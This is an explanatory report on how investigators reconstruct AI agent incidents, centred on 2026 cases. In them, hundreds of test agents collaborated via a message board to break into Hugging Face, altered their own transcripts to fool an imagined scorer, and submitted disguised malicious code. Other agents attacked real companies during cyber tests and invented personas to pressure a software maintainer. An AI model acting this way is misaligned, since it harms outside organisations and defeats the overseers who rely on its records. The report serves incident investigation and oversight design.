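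Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the transcripts hold a bit over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board. The second figure is lower because a transcript can be incomplete. In three cases, the message appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript had stopped. The sample of 100 had 93 exact matches, which is compatible with a true second figure between about 86 and 97 per cent. It had one complete miss, which is compatible with a first figure anywhere from about 94.5 to almost 100 per cent, so the sample alone does not quite establish "well over 95". A separate estimate, that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity, fits the sample well, but readers cannot check it because OpenAI had the researchers withhold part of the method.

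Sampling messages from the board also cannot reveal agents that never posted there. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package server, but agents also passed files through outside services. The figures also measure volume, not importance. An attack can depend on one command, and a set of records that is 90 per cent complete might still lack it. Missing a tenth of the records matters much less for reconstructing the general course of events, because about 700 agents were attacking and reporting to each other as they went, and other agents usually discussed anything important.

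### When the records themselves are false

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had altered. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they seem to have been trying to fool it rather than human investigators. But most plans for investigating AI assume that a transcript is a neutral record of what an agent did, and the discovery weakens that assumption.

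The usual safeguards for digital evidence prove only that a record has not changed since investigators collected it. Investigators compute a digital fingerprint of each file when they collect it, store the file where nobody can change it, and log everyone who handles it. To check whether the record was true when the system wrote it, they need a second record from somewhere the agent could not reach, such as the logs of the service it was contacting. Hugging Face's logs could serve this purpose for the attack itself, although Wijk and colleagues' assignment did not extend to checking the companies' technical accounts.

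Investigators notice clumsy alterations more easily than subtle ones. The researchers found the altered transcripts only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them, and the later search also missed at least one case they already knew about. They found no subtler alterations but could not rule them out. Their main reason for doubting that any existed is sensible. If some agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable forgery, there should be traces of attempts in between. A search for agents manipulating their own chains of thought to fool the scorer also found nothing, which offers some further reassurance.

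The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control of the computers it ran on. Agents had sometimes tried to delete messages before then, apparently without success. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy in any important way, but they had no transcripts from July 19 to check this against. If OpenAI had copied the board every day from July 8, comparing the copies would have exposed most deletions.

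### Putting events in order

To decide whether one agent was following another's instructions or had the idea first, an investigator has to know which agent acted first. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not recover with the time and computing power available.

Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated when each step happened. Agents sometimes came across the real time while working, for example in a reply from a website. The researchers used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, they would date step 220 to 14:10. This method is inaccurate when steps differ greatly in length. If step 210 was a command that took 25 minutes, step 220 happened after 14:25.

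To test the estimates, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 90 per cent were within about a minute, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur in clusters, where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The researchers' times were right to within seconds for the ten they had taken from a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten they had estimated.

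That is precise enough to show that the attack grew quickly on the morning of July 11, but not which of two agents acting a minute apart was copying the other. The researchers found three agents that seemed to have altered their records before the agent that made the technique popular, but noted that the dates might be wrong. Another alteration appeared to predate the message board, and they concluded that they had probably misdated or misread it.

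### Sixty-five years of reading

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). OpenAI did not allow the researchers to publish exact lengths. If the average was 2 million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words at the common rate of three words to four tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 years at 2,000 working hours a year, with no time for taking notes or rereading. A hundred people could divide the transcripts and finish in about eight months, but each would have read only about a hundredth of the material.

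AI systems can do the reading far faster. By the third visit, OpenAI was allowing the researchers to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 2.6 billion tokens in six and a half minutes. They used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI first had to remove its cybersecurity filters, which had interfered with the work much as commercial filters had obstructed Hugging Face. The model went through the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It rated each passage it flagged from 1 to 5. Other AI systems then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up the results. The whole investigation used computing credits worth about $400,000 and produced well over a thousand pages of AI-written analysis, only part of which the researchers could check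 by hand.

The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers searched for agents that had considered warning a human about what was happening, the analysts returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Results could also depend heavily on how the researchers worded a question. About 20 per cent of agents counted as showing an interest in altering their transcripts under a strict definition, and about 50 per cent under a looser one.

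The AI analysts were also too trusting. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues worry that such summaries made the agents' motives look better, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

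GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only a small minority of the agents. The researchers saw no sign of it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The model was probably not covering up systematically, because its analysis produced a great deal of damaging evidence, including the altered records. Still, an investigator of a human crime would not ask a suspect to summarise the files. Using a second model from another developer would help, though models trained in similar ways may miss the same things. Investigators could also plant passages of known misconduct in the transcripts to at least measure how often the analysts miss it.

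Errors of this kind affect some conclusions much more than others. If an AI analyst reports that an agent found credentials, a person can check by opening the transcript at that point, but checking a report that no agent ever tried to warn a human requires reading everything again. The count of 96 transcripts with altered records is therefore a minimum, and the finding that no agent alerted anyone would be wrong if the search missed a single warning. Wijk and colleagues thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people alone could not have done the job in the time they had.

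### Records that have to exist beforehand

Many of these difficulties came from decisions OpenAI had made before the incident. The most useful precaution would be a log that the agent cannot alter, written by a separate system and stored under separate credentials. The July agents showed the value of this by accident. Many edited or deleted the activity logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which another system had recorded.

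Each agent also needs its own identity. OpenAI's agents shared a login and chose their own names on the message board, so the researchers had to infer who wrote each message from its context. They mistook one prominent agent's name for a phase of a project and did not realize this until their third visit. Nineteen agents had published cryptographic keys for signing their messages by the end of July 13, which gave them a better way to prove authorship than the company had provided. If OpenAI had issued each agent separate credentials and recorded the time of every action, it could have used a simple search to answer much of what took the researchers days to estimate.

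Ezell and colleagues give a fuller list of what developers should record. It covers the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, including its filters and the code around the model, with timestamps, session identifiers and version numbers. It also covers the random seed and other settings, changes between versions, how the agent gained access to each tool, and each tool's state before and after use. With these records and a stored copy of the model, investigators could rerun a task under conditions close to the original.

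Such records are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that the company can extend when an incident needs investigating, with longer periods for risky uses such as handling money. As of 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Thirty days may be too short, because OpenAI took about 40 days to open a security incident after its staff first noticed the message board. Under a 30-day rule, the records of that first warning would already have been deleted.

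Expense is a weak reason not to keep text. At about four characters per token, the 2.6 billion tokens in the example above would take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Saving the contents of the chips' memory would cost vastly more and is hardly practical with current tools. Copies of models and of the machines agents work on fall between these extremes, and a company could reasonably save them at intervals or when an alarm goes off.

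Privacy is a more serious objection. An agent that manages someone's email or bank account will leave a log full of that person's secrets, and a large store of such logs would be worth stealing. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases and suggest limiting which customers qualify for such agreements. That seems right for agents that could do serious damage, though a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want both a capable agent and no stored record. In such cases the customer could keep the log instead of the developer. The objection is much weaker for internal tests like OpenAI's, where an agent's work should contain few customer secrets.

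Companies also have trade secrets to protect, since a chain of thought can help a competitor imitate a model. This is a reason to limit who sees the records rather than to avoid keeping them. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access, either at the company's offices or through a restricted connection. OpenAI gave the outside researchers access at its offices.

Some record-keeping may become compulsory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU's AI Act, which applies in stages, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and contains rules on how long to keep the logs, though an internal research model would not obviously count as high-risk. Insurers' requirements could apply more widely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling any major AI claim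 and approve panels of specialist responders in advance. Companies would then have a financial reason to keep their logs, because deleting them would make it harder to get a claim paid.

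## How can investigators find out why an AI system did it?

An investigator with a complete set of records would know what each agent did and when, but not why. On July 11, one agent found a way to read private data at Hugging Face, others learned of it from the message board, and hundreds joined the attack that day. Several explanations fit this order of events. The agents may have joined because their tasks were impossible, because training had rewarded them for working together, or because nobody stopped them. To call any of these a cause, an investigator has to show that without it the attack would probably not have happened, or would have been milder.

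Investigators can establish some causes by comparing the records of different agents, and others by rerunning the model with one condition changed. The hardest question is how training produced the behaviour, and usually only the developer has the material to answer it.

### Three ways of looking for causes

In root-cause analysis, an investigator works backward from the harm, asking why each event happened, until they reach a cause that someone could fix. Engineers often draw the result as a fault tree, with the harm at the top and the conditions that could produce it below, joined by "and" if all of them are necessary or "or" if any one is enough. The break-in at Hugging Face required an agent that would attack, a route to the internet and a failure to stop the test. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

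This calculation suits pumps and valves better than agents. A persistent agent is more likely to attempt an attack and also more likely to find a way out of its sandbox, so the conditions are not independent and the real risk is higher than the calculated one. A fault tree also includes only the routes its author thought of, and the July agents found one that OpenAI had not anticipated. The search for a single root cause can stop too early, at whatever is easiest to fix. On July 6, OpenAI blocked the flaw its agents had used, and two days later the agents found another.

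Human-factors classification sorts causes into standard categories so that investigators can compare many accidents. Ezell and colleagues cite aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The advice to let the test continue in June would probably count as supervision. But categorising a decision does not explain it. The categories were also designed for people, such as pilots who may be tired or distracted. A model may have received thousands of rewards for cheating, and pilots experience nothing closely comparable.

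Systems analysis looks at the whole organisation. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese and argued that accidents happen when the holes line up. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, so an investigator using her approach asks who was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what they knew, and why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time. At OpenAI, this would mean asking why the leaders handling the July 5 incident had not heard about the message board.

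Reason's comparison works less well when agents are searching for the holes, because hundreds of them can find a combination that would almost never occur by chance. Leveson's approach can account for this searching, but it requires interviews and internal documents, and it tends to produce a long, unranked list of contributing factors. Neither approach explains why a model chose one action over another.

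### A framework for agents

Ezell and colleagues designed their 2025 framework to add the model itself to this kind of analysis. It has three groups of factors.

| Factor | What it covers | Example | Information that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and scaffolding | Human raters reward agreeable answers over correct ones | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, records of changes between versions |
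| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A vague instruction, or a tool with more access than the task needs | The user's instructions, outside material the agent read, each tool's permissions, condition and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent overlooks a file or misreads its instructions | Chain of thought, responses and actions, which also help with the other two factors |

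For all three, investigators also need timestamps, the model's exact version and settings, and ideally access to the model so they can rerun the task.

System factors are present wherever the agent runs, so a single one can cause many similar incidents. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors result from the other two. In the invented case of the online shop, the agent correctly observed that the file names matched, but misunderstood this as proof that the photographs were the same. It then decided not to compare the files and carried out the deletion without a mistake. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable faults, without assuming that the model thinks as a person does.

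Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal private data. The public documents indicated that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, the researchers would need the assistant's logs and reasoning. The answer affects the remedy, because a model that cannot tell who is giving an instruction needs different training from one that can tell and still complies.

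### What caused the attack on Hugging Face?

The strongest evidence is which tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. But these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Some of the solved tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Either that estimate is too high, or models got some of their correct answers without using the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer.

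The agents' persistence also contributed. They rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that the longer it allowed them to work, the more likely they were to use the message board. They all used the same package server, which gave them a way to communicate.

To study the effect of the missing safeguards, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffolding and system prompt. This is good evidence of a cause, because OpenAI changed the conditions but kept the tasks the same. But it changed the scaffolding and system prompt together, so the result does not separate their effects. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little for a test of this size. If one agent in 20 would attack without the safeguards, one in 2,000 would attack with them, which is still ten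 agents out of 20,000.

The agents also badly misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out a shortcut to the correct answers. They didn't submit these answers because, after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Much of their attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI did not use one, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

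Ezell and colleagues' framework covers the agent and its surroundings but not the people supervising it, so it has no obvious place for the alerts that nobody acted on. An investigator who used only this framework could explain the agents' behaviour well and never ask why staff let the test run. HFACS or Leveson's method would cover that question, so a large investigation probably needs one of them as well.

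OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The scale was unusual, but the behaviour was less so. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. If that is right, removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would make a repeat less likely in that test but do little to prevent one in other tests.

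Experts also disagree about what to emphasise. A critic named Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argued that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. The agents were hacking because people had told them to, and those human decisions made the attack possible. But the agents' instructions limited them to one flaw in one program and did not mention Hugging Face, so an investigator still has to explain why so many of them went further.

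### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. The agents joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents, whom they called peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

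Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. One expected to stop running before it could benefit, and reasoned, in the researchers' paraphrase, that helping "would be altruistic". Another found credentials for a cloud computing service and considered whether it could use them. It looked to the other agents rather than OpenAI for permission, noting that no agent had placed a hold on the credentials and that the message board did not prohibit using them.

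Agents also sometimes held back, though not always out of concern for others. One had planned to tamper with the scoring process at the end of its run, but abandoned the plan minutes before submitting. It had estimated that tampering would help only if its existing answer was wrong, which it thought less than 5 per cent likely, while the risk of ruining its result might be more than 20 per cent.

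The agents' stated purpose matters because the two main accounts of the incident disagree about their motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Keeping answers off the internet would remove much of the temptation if OpenAI is right. But if Wijk and colleagues are right, agents might attack a site that held no answers because they thought they could learn about the scoring there.

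One leading agent's behaviour supports the second account. It pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, assigned other agents to look for a link, and seemed to give up when they found none. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may simply have stopped running.

### Why a chain of thought is evidence and not proof

Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its answer. They also cite experiments in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, according to Wijk and colleagues, and the July agents seemed to assume that no scorer would read theirs. These points make the agents' reasoning more credible, but it may still have been incomplete.

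Agents can also be wrong about events. One agent started the main message board, and its first message inspired others to join. It did not seem to understand this, and later reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. An investigator who relied on its account would have overestimated how often agents invent message boards independently.

The agents may have helped their peers out of a habit learned in training, rather than a desire to help. They received requests and assignments on the message board and may have taken them for instructions. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they complied.

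*Model Incrimination*, a paper on establishing whether a model meant to do harm, proposes using the chain of thought to generate hypotheses and then testing them by changing the model's environment. Nobody can look up the true reason for an action, so the paper relies on independent experiments that agree. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* supports such testing on the grounds that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. One such explanation is confusion about the rules, but it fits the July agents poorly because they recognised that the attack was out of bounds.

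An investigator could use this method to settle the disagreement about motive. In a properly sealed copy of the test, half the agents would receive the original instructions, and the other half would also be told that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to fool the scorer, the second half should submit their answers and rarely attack a copy of the site. If they attacked it as often as the first half, fooling the scorer was not the main reason. A further experiment could replace the impossible tasks with difficult but solvable ones.

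### What METR would ask, and what it would need

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that it was responsible, METR published a framework for investigating serious cases in which AI agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the framework's questions and the access METR asks for. The right-hand column below lists the access most likely to help answer each question.

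| Subject | Question | Most useful access |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models took part, in what conditions, and with which safeguards? | Transcripts and staff interviews |
| Character | How did the agents' reasoning change, and did they deceive people or collude? | Complete transcripts |
| Character | Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run every model involved in similar situations |
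| Origin | Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of the training data, and retraining with some of it removed |
| Origin | Would the developer's planned changes deal with the causes? | Staff interviews and tests of the corrected model |

METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. It argues that investigations should be routine, partly because its survey of major AI companies, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

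Most outside researchers receive far less access than this. Staff interviews are probably the easiest part and could reveal a great deal, since investigators cannot tell from a transcript why someone included impossible tasks or switched off a safeguard. Searching training data is harder. Investigators would write a description of the behaviour, have an AI model check past training runs for it, and record how often it appeared and whether it was rewarded. The count would depend on the description and on the AI's reliability, as it did when Wijk and colleagues searched the July transcripts.

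Their own investigation covered much of the scope and character of the behaviour, but its terms didn't cover the behaviour's origin. They also couldn't run the research model, though someone could later if OpenAI allowed it to be used again.

### How many reruns are enough?

If a behaviour appears in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If it appears once in 1,000 runs on average, investigators who do 1,000 reruns have a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. They need about 3,000 reruns for a 95 per cent chance, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

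By the same calculation, investigators who rerun a task 3,000 times without seeing the behaviour can be fairly confident that it appears less than once in 1,000 runs. But they would have a 55 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 5,000 runs, and a developer that ran 20,000 agents would see it about four times on average. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July test.

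Comparing two conditions takes far more runs. Suppose a proposed fix cuts the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. By the usual statistical standards, investigators would need about 47,000 runs with the fix and 47,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A developer might manage that many, but an outside team with a limited budget could not if each run took days.

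Investigators can save effort by starting reruns partway through. Assuming at least 20,000 agents were launched in July, at most about 6 per cent joined the message board. But once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the board's established members took part. An investigator studying why agents joined the attack could start each rerun when an agent reads about it, and would learn a good deal from a few dozen runs. To study how agents found the board, the investigator would need to start from the beginning and do many more runs.

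All these figures assume that runs are independent, and in July they were not. One agent's discovery reached hundreds of others, so 3,000 agents sharing a message board are closer to one trial of a group than to 3,000 trials of an agent. To learn how often a group turns to attack, investigators would have to rerun the whole group many times. Existing records can partly substitute for those reruns. Another message board had been running for about five hours when the main one began, and the agent that started the main one did not know about it. Together with the boards of May and June, this suggests that OpenAI's agents did not need an extraordinary accident to begin communicating.

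### Looking for the origin in training

OpenAI has published some evidence about the behaviour's origin. It used AI to review the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, including training runs, and found cases in which models had earned rewards for the kinds of conduct seen in July. In one, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator control of its computer and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

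Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to have, increased sharply. OpenAI believes this came from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful.

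The explanation is plausible, since rewarding an action generally makes a model repeat it. But a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model may succeed at more kinds of cheating regardless of the rewards. To test whether the rewards were responsible, investigators could take an early copy of the model, retrain it without the rewarded cases of probing, and compare its behaviour with the original's. If it still broke out of its sandbox as often, those rewards were not the main cause.

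Retraining a leading model is expensive, and a smaller substitute may not behave the same way. Removing one set of data at a time can also miss causes that act together. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. OpenAI, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator who removed only one of them might have seen little improvement and wrongly ruled it out as a cause.

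Testing copies of the model that the developer saved during training takes fewer resources. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, before tests of a finished model could have caught it. Running the same test on a series of saved copies would show roughly when the behaviour appeared, so investigators could concentrate on the training data from that period.

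Knowing when a behavior first appeared may not identify its cause. In an invented example, a developer checks ten copies of a coding model saved at different points in training and finds that the seventh is the first to claim it ran tests that it never ran. Between the sixth copy and the seventh, the developer had added new tasks, changed how it graded answers and allowed the model to work for longer. Any one of these changes, or two of them together, could be the cause.

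To find out, the developer could retrain the model from the sixth copy six times, leaving out each change and each pair of changes in turn. It could instead train the model to stop making false reports on the tasks where the developer had found them. But without knowing what caused them, the developer would have less reason to expect the improvement to carry over to untested tasks.

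## How do AI companies and testers review their own incidents?

The developer usually holds the transcripts, the model and the training data, so the first detailed account of an AI incident tends to come from the company whose system caused it. Software companies have written such accounts, called blameless postmortems, for years. In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to write them about agents that had attacked real organisations. Their reviews were fast and sometimes very frank. But the companies chose what to search, what to publish and how to describe it, and one company's first explanation held up for less than six weeks.

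### The blameless postmortem

An engineer who causes an outage has usually done something that made sense at the time. The people writing a blameless postmortem therefore ask what in the system allowed an ordinary mistake to do so much damage, and they don't punish the engineer. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the practice in a 2012 essay that drew on accident research in medicine and aviation. Google described its own version in a 2016 book on running large online services.

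A typical postmortem begins by summarizing the incident and stating who lost service or data, and for how long. A timeline follows, from the first fault through detection to repair. The writers then list the contributing factors, what worked, and where they were merely lucky. They finish with a list of changes, each with a named owner and a due date. In the invented case of the online shop, they would look beyond the engineer who let the agent delete files. They might note that the shop's standard settings gave every agent that power, and assign someone to change the settings by Friday.

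Blameless reviews suit AI less well than ordinary software. When faulty code causes an outage, engineers can correct it and confirm that the fault is gone. A model's behaviour comes from training that nobody fully understands, so a fix may work in the cases its developer tests and fail in others. These reviews also depend on people being more truthful when they have nothing to fear, and investigators have no similar reason to trust a model's account of itself.

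### Two reviews from 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2. In the longer one, OpenAI admitted that before the release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future releases, even when the numbers looked good.

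Anthropic's September 2025 review dealt with three infrastructure bugs that had made its Claude models give worse answers. From August 5, one bug sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change in how the servers shared traffic raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour of August 31. Two other bugs appeared in late August, so different users saw different symptoms. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about.

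In both cases, the people affected were customers, who noticed the problem and complained. Most of the organisations that AI agents attacked in 2026 had no such warning.

### Anthropic searches its own records

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

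The six runs made up three incidents, all in tests built by an outside company called Irregular. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

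Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and found all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, so without Anthropic's search there might have been no investigation.

In the report, Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It also noted, cautiously, that only the newest of the three models stopped.

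Both the count of incidents and the diagnosis later changed. The July review had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. On September 9 Anthropic reported this and the results of a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

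The search found all four known incidents, but this is limited evidence that it would catch others. A search that catches only 70 per cent of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The reviewers also knew what the four looked like before they began, which may have made them easier to find. The search was large enough that it is unlikely to have missed many incidents, but it could have missed a few unusual ones.

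### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Its main evidence was that the models had written this in their chains of thought. In September, it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

To examine that belief, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single results from the run without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic now blames two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model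 interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

The research model also looked worse after Anthropic reran it from earlier points. It usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck. That undermined the most reassuring comparison in the July report.

Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it disclosed a decision that an outsider would have struggled to discover. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks meant to teach the model limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a job was impossible. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one, which it now considers a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a copy trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the final model.

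### A government tester reviews itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that week. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a research system through a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the relevant machines. AISI's *Incident Report* reviews 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total directed at real people and organisations.

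Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It listed as contributing factors the agents' persistence, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet access without dedicated monitoring, and the lack of explicit prohibitions. It also reported evidence that the misconfiguration only partly explained the behavior, since some agents had gone out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a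 worse outcome.

AISI sells no models, so it had less reason than a company to play down their behaviour, but it still had an interest in appearing competent. It wrote that it had identified the behaviour "through our own procedures", which is true, although the activity began on July 25 and a general security alert detected it three days later.

Anthropic confirmed that its agent had invented the identities. OpenAI said its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways the test's instructions prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding about the lack of explicit prohibitions, unless the instructions differed between runs, which anyone with copies of them could quickly check.

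### Meta's few sentences

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Fortune (2026) credits The Information, a technology news site, with the first report. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* points out that Meta did not name the company, identify the systems its model had reached or say whether the incident had exposed any data. On public radio, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

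*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that Irregular called the Meta incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular also said that no issues remained open and that it was preparing a paper on running such tests securely. Both companies had the same problem with the same contractor, but Anthropic published a timeline, the number of runs it had searched and eventually a transcript, while Meta issued a brief statement. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal disclosure obligations.

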